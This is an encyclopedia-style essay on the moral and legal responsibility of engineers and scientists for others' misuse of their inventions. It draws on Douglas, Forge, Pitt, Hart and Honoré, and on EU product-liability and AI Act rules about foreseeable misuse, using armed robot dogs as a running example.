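# Engineers' responsibility for how their inventions are used, and the norms of dual-use research

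## The question: when a maker answers for what others do

Engineers' responsibility for how others use their inventions is a subject in engineering ethics and moral philosophy. It covers what inventors, engineers and scientists owe when someone else does harm with their work, and when a careful maker could have foreseen that harm. Engineers began to write ethical norms for their own practice in the first half of the twentieth century, and philosophers joined them from the late 1970s, as Whitbeck recounts in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* (2004). The same concern underlies the norms of dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm.

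Suppose a firm sells a general-purpose walking robot about the size of a large dog. Customers can attach whatever a job needs, such as a camera or a gas detector, to a rail along its back. One buyer bolts a rifle to the rail and shoots someone by remote control. What are the buyer, the firm, and the designer at the firm who drew the rail each responsible for?

The buyer is the easy part: he meant to shoot someone and he did. The designer is harder, because the answer seems to depend on what was going on in her head, which the victim never knew and which may have made no difference to the shooting. Four versions of the story differ in this way:

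- The designer never thought of it. She had cameras in mind, and weapons did not occur to her.
- The designer thought of it and shrugged. She saw that a rail that holds a camera might hold a rifle, told nobody and changed nothing.
- The designer heard about this buyer. Before the robot shipped, a colleague in sales told her what he planned to do with it.
- The designer drew the gun mount. She made the attachment herself, and made it to hold a rifle.

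Some real makers have been in or near these positions. Ghost Robotics and SWORD International, two American companies, unveiled a four-legged robot with a 6.5mm rifle in 2021, so they belong with the designer of the gun mount. Matthews (2026) gives this example in *Machine-gun-armed robot dogs appear in El Salvador's Haiti offensive*, an article about footage of robot dogs carrying firearms beside Salvadoran soldiers in Port-au-Prince. Nobody has verified that those robots fired, and officials have not named the manufacturer, so its position is unknown. Boston Dynamics, another American robot maker, faced a milder version of the case in which a maker hears about the buyer. In 2021 the art collective MSCHF put a paintball gun on the company's robot dog, Spot, and let internet users steer it around a gallery full of artworks. The Daily Dot reported that the company learned of the plan beforehand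 and suggested giving Spot an arm with a paintbrush instead. When MSCHF went ahead, the company condemned any portrayal of its technology "that promotes violence, harm, or intimidation", in a statement reproduced by The Conversation.

### Cause, blame and liability

If the designer draws the same rail and the firm makes the same sale, her place in the chain of events, and so her causal responsibility, is the same whether she never thought of rifles, thought of them and didn't care, or heard about the buyer and kept quiet. Her moral responsibility, meaning how much blame she deserves, clearly differs. The distinction is even sharper for things that cannot deserve blame at all. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, a faulty gasket is responsible for a car's breakdown, but nobody blames it morally. Calling a captain responsible for a shipwreck, by contrast,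 singles out the captain's conduct, among many causes, as calling for moral judgment.

Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and usually some control over it, must have been able to know what might follow, and must have acted freely. In every version of the case, the designer acted freely and contributed something, so her blame depends mostly on what she knew. The designer who never thought of rifles can plead ignorance only if she could not reasonably have known; otherwise she was negligent. The designer who shrugged cannot plead ignorance. She can still argue that the risk was small enough to accept, but if it was not, she was reckless. The designer who heard about the buyer knew of one man's plan, not just a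 general possibility, and could have asked the firm to hold his order. The designer who drew the gun mount also intended her work to be used with a gun, although she may have had an army's lawful use in mind and not this shooting.

Luck complicates judgments of blame. Suppose two designers are equally indifferent to how their robots might be used, but only one's robot is ever armed and kills someone. Some philosophers hold that blame depends only on what is internal to a person, such as her awareness and choices, so the two designers are equally to blame despite the death. This view is appealing because neither designer chose her firm's customers. But criminal courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder, and most people would feel that only the designer whose robot killed someone has a victim's family to face.

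That feeling may be about who should bear the loss rather than who is to blame. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people think a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase should help to pay for it, even though he could have avoided the risk only by staying out of the shop. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein explains this by asking whether losses should lie where they fall. If nobody pays the shopkeeper, he bears the whole cost of a risk that somebody else brought in. A legislature could reason in the same way about the robot firm, which profits from every sale while strangers carry part of the risk. It could hold the firm strictly liable, which means the firm would have to compensate victims whether or not anyone there did wrong.

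Philosophers disagree about how far the law may depart from blame in this way. H. L. A. Hart, whose work shaped the modern debate, held that legal responsibility exists to give people who are able to choose a reason to behave well, by making the consequences of their choices known, rather than to measure wickedness. On this view, a court can order the firm to pay without finding that it did anything shameful. The designer who shrugged may also deserve blame that no court will ever impose. Michael Moore wants the law to follow moral desert much more closely, but this commits him to calling every form of strict liability illegitimate, which would condemn much settled legal practice.

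Blame and compensation concern a shooting that has already happened. Responsibility can also be forward-looking, meaning that a person owes it to others to ensure that something happens or does not happen. Whitbeck treats this sense as the central one in engineering ethics. A rule such as "do not take bribes" specifies an act and takes little expertise to follow, whereas engineers who are responsible for public safety have to work out how to achieve it. For the rail, they could change the fitting, check customers, add a term to the sales contract or raise the matter with the head of the firm. Whitbeck compares such problems to design problems, which rarely have one correct solution but do have clearly unacceptable ones. She also warns that trying to prevent every harmful misuse can block valuable uses. Removing the rail, for example, would also prevent the robot from carrying a gas detector.

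Backward-looking blame depends largely on forward-looking duty. People blame the captain for the wreck because keeping the ship safe was his job. So people who disagree about whether designers should think about weapons will also disagree about whether the one who shrugged did anything wrong, even if they agree on every fact. Duty can also depend on what has already happened. Whitbeck observes that someone who causes a bad situation usually has some responsibility for dealing with it, and this applies even to a designer who had no way of knowing. After the first shooting she does know, so for every robot the firm sells from then on, she is a designer who has thought of it.

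### Scientist, engineer and company

Whitbeck argues that a designer cannot leave misuse entirely to the sales department, using a distinction from the philosopher John Ladd. Official responsibility comes with a job description and can pass completely from one employee to another, but professional responsibility stays with the person who has the expertise. The designer must therefore draw attention to a danger she can see, even if vetting customers is someone else's job.

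How much an engineer can foresee is disputed. The biomedical engineer Sujata Bhatia argues that nobody understands how a technology might be used or misused better than its designer, and that engineers therefore share the culpability if they fail to weigh the long-term effects and give proper guidance. *Designing the Future* (Kaplan-Leiserson, 2015) contrasts this with the ethicist Deborah Johnson's complaint that engineers have long been told to mind the technical work and leave the rest alone, like cogs. Bhatia is surely right about what the machine can do, but less clearly right about what people will do with it. The designer knows how much weight the rail will bear, while the sales department knows who ordered the robot and where it went. The company has most of the control, since it sets the price, writes the contract and can turn a customer away, but its knowledge is spread among many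 people.

The scientist who worked out how a four-legged machine keeps its balance is further removed from how the machine is used. Science aims to find out how things are, while engineering aims to make something that does a job for someone. Any reader can use the scientist's finding, and she may never have heard of the rail. She controls what she studies and whether she publishes, but almost nothing after that. Whitbeck notes a corresponding difference in the institutions. Engineering societies had codes of ethics in the early decades of the twentieth century, whereas the American Physical Society issued its first in 1992 and confined it to research ethics. Whitbeck suggests that before then, physicists saw their work as a discipline, which advances a subject, rather than a profession, which applies its knowledge for the good of other people.

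For much of the last century, this difference became a rule for deciding who was responsible. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that scientists who pursue knowledge for its own sake should not answer for its effects on society. He thought that no other field carried such a burden, and that it would hamper work that already demanded a person's full effort. Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the US government, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, described research in a way that fitted this view. Public money would pay for basic research, and industry would later use the results to make useful things. Whoever applied the science could then be held responsible for the consequences.

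That division has lost most of its authority. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, describes how recent statements of scientists' duties tie social responsibility to the freedom to do research, whereas the older view set the two against each other. The International Science Council (2020), for instance, asks for responsibility "at all levels" of scientific work and for recognition of its possible harms. In 2003, Douglas had answered Bridgman's complaint about an unfair burden. She argued that scientists are responsible only for the consequences they could foresee, and that everyone has this duty and nobody ever excused scientists from it. The book chapter *Outcomes of Scientific Research* (2019) accepts that pure research reaches the world through applied research, but treats tracing that route as a necessary step before deciding what pure scientists are responsible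 for.

Robot dogs show how hard it would be to decide where on that route responsibility passes from one person to another. Researchers and a former official interviewed by Martina (2026) for *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* said that Unitree, a Chinese company, based its most successful models on advances in four-legged movement that the US Army Research Laboratory and other military programmes had funded. Unitree's Go2, launched in 2023, sells for $1,600, and Chinese state television has shown another of the company's robots armed and on exercise with troops. A line between research and application would divide the career of one of the researchers, Gavin Kenneally, who worked on the Army-funded project at the University of Pennsylvania and later became chief executive of Ghost Robotics, the firm that helped to put a rifle on a robot in 2021.

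In most cases the scientist is still much less responsible than the designer of the gun mount, because she knew less about how her work would be used and could do less about it. Others can examine her knowledge and control case by case, and if she did know how her work would be used, calling it "pure" research does not excuse her.

### General-purpose, cheap, and past recall

These ideas are harder to apply to general-purpose machines, because the design reveals little about what any one buyer wants the machine for. Matthews reports that El Salvador first presented its robot dogs, in September 2026, as equipment for detecting illicit substances, and that the footage from Haiti two months later showed them with guns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a design sets conditions for what users do without determining it, and that people often use technologies in ways their designers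 did not foresee. The maker of a general-purpose product knows there will be uses she cannot list in advance, so not foreseeing a particular one is an odd sort of excuse.

A low price weakens a maker's control over how its product is used, because a firm that sells tens of thousands of robots at $1,600 cannot visit every customer the way a firm with a dozen can. If others can copy the design, a buyer the firm turns away may just go to another seller. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, raised a more extreme form of this worry in *Wired* in 2000. As Kaplan-Leiserson summarises him, robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology add two dangers that nuclear technology lacked: far more people can get hold of them, and their products may be able to copy themselves.

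Some things can't be recalled once they are released. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, onto the internet. It multiplied much faster than he expected and got out of control. Worms were then so new that one commentator wondered whether he had been negligent at all, an excuse that no one would accept today. The robot firm has more control than he did, because it can refuse to supply spare parts or stop updating the software, while someone who has published a finding has no similar way to limit its use.

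Van de Poel and Sand point out that blame, accountability and duties about the future may each require a different type of control, so the common assumption that nobody can be responsible for what lies beyond their control needs refining. The designer controlled the rail but not the trigger, and the firm controlled the sale. If a product can't be recalled, its maker can control it only before release, when she knows least about what people will do with it.

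The argument therefore starts with foresight, then turns to the buyer's free choice, harm that the maker foresaw but did not intend, and the defense that someone else would have built the robot anyway. The case of many engineers who each make one part comes next, followed by the norms that particular fields have adopted, beginning with the life sciences and ending with armed robots.

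## What an inventor can be expected to foresee

Ignorance excuses a maker only if she could not reasonably have known better, so judging her responsibility requires deciding how far ahead a reasonable maker would look. An example from Douglas's *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) helps to distinguish four kinds of outcome. A landowner sets fire to a field one dry summer to clear it of brush. The cleared field is an intended outcome. If he also expects smoke to drift over the nearby houses, but doesn't want it to, the smoke is a foreseen outcome. If the fire spreads to the next farm and he never thought of that, the damage is foreseeable but not foreseen, because any reasonable person who knew what he knew would have thought of it. If the heat sets off a wartime shell that nobody knew was there, the explosion is unforeseeable.

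Whether an outcome is foreseeable depends partly on what the person knows. If the landowner had an old army map of the field in his desk, he should have thought of the shell. It also depends on how specifically one describes the outcome. "Someone will misuse this one day" is true of every tool, while hardly any maker could predict which customer will hurt whom. A useful description falls between these and includes the kind of misuse, the sort of person who might attempt it and roughly how likely that is. "A buyer will put a gun on the rail" is specific enough for the robot's designer to act on. Two American firms showed a rifle on a four-legged robot in 2021, so she would now have trouble claiming that nobody could have thought of it.

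### Douglas's argument from ordinary duties

Douglas argues from three premises that scientists have the same duty of foresight as everyone else. The first is that everyone must avoid recklessness and negligence. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she defines recklessness as knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence as creating one "unknowingly but faultily". A landowner whose fire spreads to a neighbour's property was reckless if he knew it might spread and didn't care, and negligent if he never thought about it. Either way he deserves blame for the neighbour's losses, even though he never wanted them.

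Feinberg lists several ways to be negligent. A person can weigh a risk too hastily, refuse to look at how large it is, act inattentively, or never consider that harm might follow. Feinberg also includes the person who weighs the risk conscientiously but has bad judgment. Blame seems out of place here, because although she fell short of the standard, she did her best and did not care too little about other people. It may still be fair to make her pay for the damage, and sensible to keep her away from dangerous work.

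Both definitions depend on the word "unreasonable". Two drivers who speed through a city both knowingly take a risk, but the one doing it for fun is reckless and the one taking an injured person to hospital is not. So a maker who foresees harm is not automatically to blame for it. She has to weigh how bad and how likely the harm is against the good the work may do. Douglas leaves open how to make the comparison and notes that it need not be a utilitarian sum of harms and benefits.

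The second premise is that being a scientist does not cancel this duty. Most roles add duties without removing any. A parent, for example, takes on obligations to a child and keeps all the others. A few roles do remove duties, such as that of a defense lawyer, who may keep quiet about a client's past crimes that anyone else ought to report, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Scientists' role responsibilities, such as reporting data honestly, answering valid criticism, reviewing colleagues' papers and training students, all serve the search for knowledge, and nobody outside science has the job of thinking about the harm a line of research might do.

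In his 1947 case for exempting scientists, Bridgman complained of an unfair burden, but he also argued that anyone who tries to understand nature "can dare to accept no handicaps", so he found limits on a scientist's tools or subject matter unthinkable. Douglas reads him as saying that knowledge is so valuable to society that society must give up its other moral claims on the people who produce it.

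Douglas replies, first, that nobody values knowledge that highly. Controlled experiments on people may be the only way to learn everything a chemical does to the body, yet no parent would hand over a child for them. This defeats the claim that knowledge outranks everything else, but a follower of Bridgman could accept moral limits on how scientists do their experiments and still deny that they need to think about what happens to the results.

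Her other reply answers that retreat better. Outsiders may be able to regulate a technology, but they have little control over the effects of knowledge once the research is finished. Many of the important choices are also made during the research, such as how to adjust a method or classify data, and may not appear in the published paper, so if the scientist doesn't think about the consequences when making them, nobody will.

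This leads to Douglas's third premise, that scientists who refuse the duty must give up autonomy to whoever carries it for them. Ethics boards for research on human subjects review a project at one stage, but overseers who did all the thinking about consequences would have to follow the project throughout and have the power to change decisions. Douglas thinks this would leave scientists little autonomy. She accepts that scientists can share part of the burden through ethics boards and public discussion, but not that they can hand over all of it.

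The threat to autonomy is a good argument to put to a university physicist, but it has much less force for an engineer in a company, whose managers can already overrule her at any stage. It also does not show that close oversight would be a mistake in the few fields where the possible harm is worst. The simpler part of the argument, that people who create risks have to think about them whatever their job title, applies to both scientists and engineers.

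Douglas's best historical example also involves a different kind of foresight from that needed to predict misuse. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, some physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe showed that this was impossible. Douglas asks who else could have done it, and surely nobody could. But Bethe was answering a question in physics, his own field, and his expertise would not have enabled him to predict what a stranger might do with a finding. Douglas later applied her view to malicious use, more cautiously, in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* If someone released a virus that researchers had made more dangerous, she would blame that person most, but the researchers might share the blame, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee.

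### Forge's wide view

The philosopher John Forge, in *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He starts from what John Mackie called the "straight rule", which holds people responsible only for what they intend. In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Forge imagines a scientist who works on reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. She wants to make new fuel rods and dispose of hazardous waste, but she knows that the same process can yield material for bombs. Under the straight rule, she is not responsible for any bombs made with that material.

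Forge objects that people routinely hold one another responsible for what they foresee. A defender of the rule could amend it by including the scientist's knowledge in her reasons: she chose the project knowing about the bombs, and that knowledge made no difference to her. The rule would then cover everything she foresaw. But it would still excuse anyone who never looked ahead, so it would favor a scientist who deliberately avoided thinking about bombs over one who worried about them. Forge's "wide view" closes this gap by also holding people responsible for outcomes they should have foreseen.

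Forge uses the example of a railway guard to explain when someone should have foreseen a harm. The guard must check that everyone is on board and the doors are closed before he signals to the driver. If he does not realise that a disabled passenger needs more time, he is responsible for any injury that follows. A member of the public on the platform might also fail to notice, but she had no special duty to look, although one would hope that she would help if she did notice. Forge concludes that some failures to foresee deserve blame only if the person already had a duty to look ahead. He thinks all scientists have such a duty because science affects people, often profoundly and not always for the better, and that since the Second World War no working scientist has had an excuse for not knowing this.

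Douglas and Forge seem to disagree about where the duty comes from, since she grounds it in ordinary morality and he grounds it in a role. Their examples explain most of the difference. The guard did not create the danger to the passenger, so he would be a bystander if it were not his job to protect her. The landowner lit the fire himself, which makes him responsible for watching it whatever his job is. Inventors are usually more like the landowner, because the risk comes from something they made. A role matters more when somebody else created the risk, as when an engineer notices a flaw in a colleague's part of the machine.

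Forge also demands more than Douglas does of scientists who foresee harm. Douglas expects that the vast majority of research should continue, perhaps with changes to how scientists do it. Forge wants scientists to justify a project with a known harmful use as if that use were its main purpose. He lets them cite a good use in its defense only if that use prevents harm, so disposing of nuclear waste would count but satisfying curiosity wouldn't. These requirements depend on his further view that morality forbids causing harm but only encourages doing good, so one could accept his account of what people should foresee without accepting them.

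### Newton, hindsight and the burden of looking ahead

Isaac Newton could not have foreseen every use of his theory of gravitation. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi generalized from such cases to defend science on the grounds of its "double unpredictability". He argued that scientists cannot predict what they will find or what others will do with it. According to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir's review of his book, Forge answers that the first claim is false, because scientists routinely rely on the predictable behavior of atoms, compounds and viruses. A successful patent application also depends on someone foreseeing a use. The second claim is sometimes true, particularly when several separate lines of work combine in a real innovation. Forge therefore concludes that scientists can sometimes, but not always, foresee where their work will lead.

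That concession does little to weaken Forge's argument. Newton could not have foreseen the outcome of his work, and neither Forge nor Douglas would blame anyone for an unforeseeable outcome. The example would support Polanyi only if all research were like Newton's, and Forge points to the fission research of 1939, when the danger of publishing was visible at the time.

Forge's most practical reply concerns grant proposals. Funders often require applicants to list the possible applications of their research, and applicants do. They usually leave out the harmful ones, but Forge sees no reason why they couldn't include them. This is fairly weak evidence that scientists can predict misuse, because a proposal is partly a sales pitch, and it is easier to forecast a use one intends to work towards than one a stranger might think of. The argument works better as a point about consistency, since a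 scientist who accepts public money on the strength of a forecast cannot then maintain that nobody can forecast anything.

A different objection is that harm looks obvious once it has happened. A jury that knows the outcome may call it foreseeable when hardly anyone foresaw it. The best protection is evidence from before the event. Douglas suggests that this is easier to find for scientists than for most people, since they work in close communities and often discuss risks and implications in journals. An investigator can check whether colleagues thought an experiment risky at the time. But searching for a warning after an accident can also mislead, because somebody has probably predicted almost every disaster, along with many that never happened. A single letter in an old journal doesn't show that a reasonable person would have acted on it.

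Finally, the duty may be too demanding, since few researchers have any training in predicting what criminals or armies will do. Douglas compares the scientist to a driver, who has the same duty of care as everyone else on the road. A scientist can do more damage and rarely knows the terrain, so the same duty takes more effort and may slow the research down. She thinks the delay is worth accepting, as it is when a careful driver arrives late. In her later statement she asks scientists to consider only outcomes that are plausible and readily foreseeable, and suggests drawing on experts from other disciplines.

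Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir object that Forge treats the scientist as an isolated person who deliberates and chooses, when real researchers compete for money, work under pressure from above and sometimes lack information that others have concealed. Concealment is not really a problem for Forge's theory, because his test is whether the researcher was in a position to know, and a researcher whose colleagues hid the information was not. Pressure is harder to deal with. A researcher with a deadline could have stopped to think, but people who have never faced that deadline can easily overestimate how much a reasonable person would have done.

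### How the law sets the standard

Judges have long used an imaginary reasonable person to decide such questions. In 1850 the English judge Baron Pollock thought that defendants should not be liable for consequences that "no reasonable man would expect to follow from his conduct" (quoted in Owen 2009). Modern product liability law applies a similar test to the product instead of the person. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so a victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may rightly expect, and courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". It therefore makes no difference whether the designer ignored a danger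 or never thought of it.

The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), would have had courts consider a product's foreseeable "use and misuse", but the final article mentions only use. The preamble still covers misuse, though it guides courts without binding them in the way the articles do. In the text from the Council of the EU, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the behaviour of children. Elsewhere the preamble limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

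The victim of an armed robot would probably struggle to show that the robot was defective just because its rail could hold a rifle, since murder is not a lawful use, even if it may be a predictable one. The manufacturer would be more likely to be liable if a stranger took control of an unarmed robot through a security flaw and drove it into someone, because poor cybersecurity can be a defect and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

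The directive includes some protection against hindsight. Courts must consider when the product went on the market, and a better product that appears later does not by itself make the earlier one defective. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. This is a demanding test of foreseeability because it depends on what anyone knew, not on what the firm had read. Member states may remove even this defense under certain conditions, so in some countries a firm may have to pay for a defect that no one could have foreseen. A firm that continues to supply software updates keeps control of its product, so it cannot rely only on what people knew on the day of the sale.

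One definition in the directive could discourage firms from recording what they foresee. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and then sells it as its manufacturer. If safety rules set no threshold, a change of purpose counts as substantial only if the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee it. On a literal reading, a dealer who armed robots and resold them might avoid a manufacturer's liability because the original firm had written "customers may fit weapons" in its assessment.

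These rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states have until the same date to write the new rules into national law. The German parliament did so in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, but the new directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. The directive therefore usually doesn't apply to a scientist who gives away her code.

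The EU's AI Act uses foreseeability to decide what a company must guard against before any harm occurs. *Article 3* defines an AI system's "intended purpose" by what its provider writes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is any other use that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A company can narrow the intended purpose by rewriting its manual, but the uses it excludes still count as misuse if they are reasonably foreseeable. Unlike the preamble to the Product Liability Directive, this definition does not require the behaviour to be lawful. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, describes anticipating such misuse as one of the Act's requirements for providers.

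Authorities began to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026), but many of its most demanding duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the definition of misuse but postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in areas that the Act lists, and August 2028 for the rest. No separate directive on AI liability will apply in the meantime, because the Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted such rules back, while the centre-right argued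 that the AI Act was enough.

Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders* calls the Act's coverage of malicious use "uneven". The amending regulation strengthened that coverage in one area by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the ban if it markets a system for that purpose. It also breaks the ban if the system's design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the company has not built in reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that people report. The law therefore holds a company responsible for failing to guard against malicious users, even though those users freely choose to make the images.

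## Whether a later user's choice clears the maker

A designer who foresaw the rifle can still say that she didn't fire it. The buyer was an adult who knew what he was doing, and nobody forced him. Makers of all kinds give this answer, and philosophers call the idea behind it the neutrality of technology. The argument runs as follows:

1. A tool does nothing by itself.
2. When someone does harm with a tool, the harm comes from that person's free choice.
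3. Responsibility for a harm belongs to the person whose free choice it came from, and to nobody else.
4. Therefore the maker of the tool is not responsible for the harm.

The conclusion depends on the words "and to nobody else". If two people can be responsible for one shooting, proving that the buyer is responsible does not show whether the designer is too.

### Pitt's defense of neutrality

Pitt (2014) gives the fullest defense of neutrality in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. Miller reconstructs his reasoning in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. If an artefact contained values in any interesting sense, people could find them by examining it, and Pitt thinks they can't. His main example is the story that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the Long Island parkways so that buses carrying Black New Yorkers could not reach the beaches. Historians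 dispute the story, but Pitt's point does not depend on whether it is true. He asks his critics to find the racism on the blueprint, where nothing makes the height of the bridge a value and the depth of the roadbed a mere measurement.

Pitt also thinks that neutrality keeps responsibility where it belongs. When a killer offers the excuse that the gun made him do it, Pitt replies that "you can't blame the machine". This supports the premise that tools do nothing by themselves, but not the premise that only the last person to make a choice is responsible. Drawing the rail and selling the robot were free choices too, so Pitt's argument doesn't excuse the people who design tools. Miller points out that weapons companies can evade responsibility by claiming that tools are neutral just as easily as a killer can by denying it.

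Critics of the view that technology is neutral usually begin with how design affects people's choices. In an argument John Danaher discusses for the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher David Morrow holds that technologies are not always neutral because they change how difficult or risky people's options are. An armed robot, for instance, lets its owner shoot someone without being there, which removes much of the danger that might have deterred him.

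The size of this effect varies from person to person. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Canada was still free to leave the gun at home, so such influence does not relieve the user of responsibility. But a designer who makes a harmful choice easier can expect more people to make it, and she has to take that into account.

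Other artefacts have harm as their purpose. Miller borrows the philosopher Eric Katz's example of the furnaces in the Nazi death camps, which differed physically from ordinary crematoria because their builders wanted speed and did not care about keeping each person's ashes separate. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if a function that expresses the value requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The robot's rail does not embody violence by this test, because a gas detector also needs the rail, but a bracket that fits only a rifle might.

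Heyndels (2023) argues in *Technology and Neutrality* that Miller's objections to Pitt mostly fail. Miller argues, for example, that hidden values can be the most effective, since people rarely notice that the bars on a city bench are there to stop homeless people from sleeping on it. Heyndels answers that a value can be hard to detect and still be detectable. His own objection is that Pitt describes artefacts only as physical objects, with a weight and a shape. This cannot explain why a hammer is a bad hammer, because it leaves out what hammers are for. Historians and anthropologists use ordinary evidence to find out what things are for, so they can also find out whether the purpose was good.

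Heyndels adds that an artefact's purpose can change in use. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but people have used it for that. If most buyers of the robot mounted guns on it, the blueprint would be the same, but the firm could no longer describe its product as an inspection robot that a few customers misuse. Heyndels still holds people, not objects, responsible. So even if Pitt were right that no artefact contains a value, the designer would have to answer for what she knew and chose.

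### When a free act breaks the chain

The law has a more respectable version of the premise that only the last person to choose is responsible. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that a later person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves an earlier one of criminal responsibility, provided that the later person means to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the English criminal courts, quotes this rule and reports that the House of Lords adopted it in *Kennedy (No 2)*. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because the man chose to inject himself.

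The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions under which an intervening agent breaks the causal chain in English and American law, and the man who armed the robot appears to meet all of them. He acted after the sale, and his act affected the outcome. He meant to do serious harm, for reasons the firm did not give him. He was a sane adult, awake and in control of his body, and nobody coerced him. If the firm had sold an armed robot to a young child, the child's act would not break the chain. The buyer's choice also might not protect a designer who wanted the victim dead, because courts have a maxim that no intended harm is too remote.

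This rule treats people as the source of their own actions, and it seems to match how most people think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology to argue that Hart and Honoré's emphasis on choice has a sound empirical basis. Such evidence can show that judges describe common sense accurately, but not that people are right to clear the earlier person of responsibility.

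Courts do not follow the rule consistently either. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds it odd that the Lords chose a drug addict craving his next dose as a model of free action. It also discusses *Wallace*, in which a woman poured acid over her former partner as he slept. His injuries left him in constant pain, and he later asked doctors in Belgium to end his life, which they did lawfully after confirming that his request was voluntary and well considered. His decision seems about as free and informed as a decision can be, and the trial judge ruled that Wallace could not be guilty of murder. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying the jury should decide whether the man's suicide was reasonably foreseeable. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm, but not of murder. The article concludes that judges should weigh several factors, including foreseeability, and not just ask whether the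 last act was free.

The law of negligence has an explicit exception for foreseeable wrongdoing. According to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, first-year law students tend to doubt that anyone should pay for a crime that somebody else committed. But under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d.) § 449*, part of an influential summary of American law, a crime does not clear the earlier person if the likelihood of that crime is what made his conduct negligent. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole a diamond bracelet. The court made the decorator pay, even though the thief had acted freely, because the purpose of locking a door is to keep thieves out.

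The exception would apply to the robot firm if a careful firm would have checked its customers in case some of them armed the robot. The buyer's decision to arm it would then be the danger the firm should have guarded against, so that decision alone would not clear the firm. Whether a careful firm would have made those checks is a separate question, and a defendant can also argue that people generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals. That defense is weaker for a company that supplied the criminal's machine than for a passer-by.

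### Forge's means principle

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge imagines a weapons researcher who accepts that it is wrong to harm people without justification but denies that this has anything to do with her, since she does experiments and calculations and nobody in her laboratory gets hurt. Forge answers with the means principle, which says that nobody may knowingly give others the means to do harm unless that harm would be justified. In a note to his chapter for Rappert and Selgelid, he describes the principle as transferring responsibility for the bad outcomes of using an artefact to its designer. "Transfer" is slightly misleading, because the principle holds the designer responsible as well as the user.

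Taken literally, it would cover almost every manufacturer, since nearly anything can injure someone. Forge limits it by distinguishing between an artefact's purposes in a written debate with the military ethicist Jai Galliott (Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The primary purpose is what the artefact was designed to do. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one, as when an assault rifle stops an attack because the attacker knows that it can kill. A secondary purpose is a use the artefact just happens to have, such as holding a flower in its barrel to cheer up a barrack room. Designers are always responsible for the primary purpose but not always for the others. Forge does not blame a truck's designer if a terrorist drives the truck into a crowd, because trucks are for moving goods.

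The kitchen knife seems similar to the truck, since its designer meant it for preparing food. She should surely be cleared, but Forge's categories probably don't explain why. Stabbing is not a quirky use like the flower in the rifle. A knife wounds people because it is sharp, which is also why cooks want it, and every manufacturer knows that a few buyers will stab someone. A better explanation is that cooks need sharp knives and the maker can do little to prevent stabbings without making the knife less useful. This is a judgment about whether the risk is reasonable, and it could change. If rounding off the tip would prevent many deaths and hardly bother cooks, a maker who refused to consider it would be harder to excuse.

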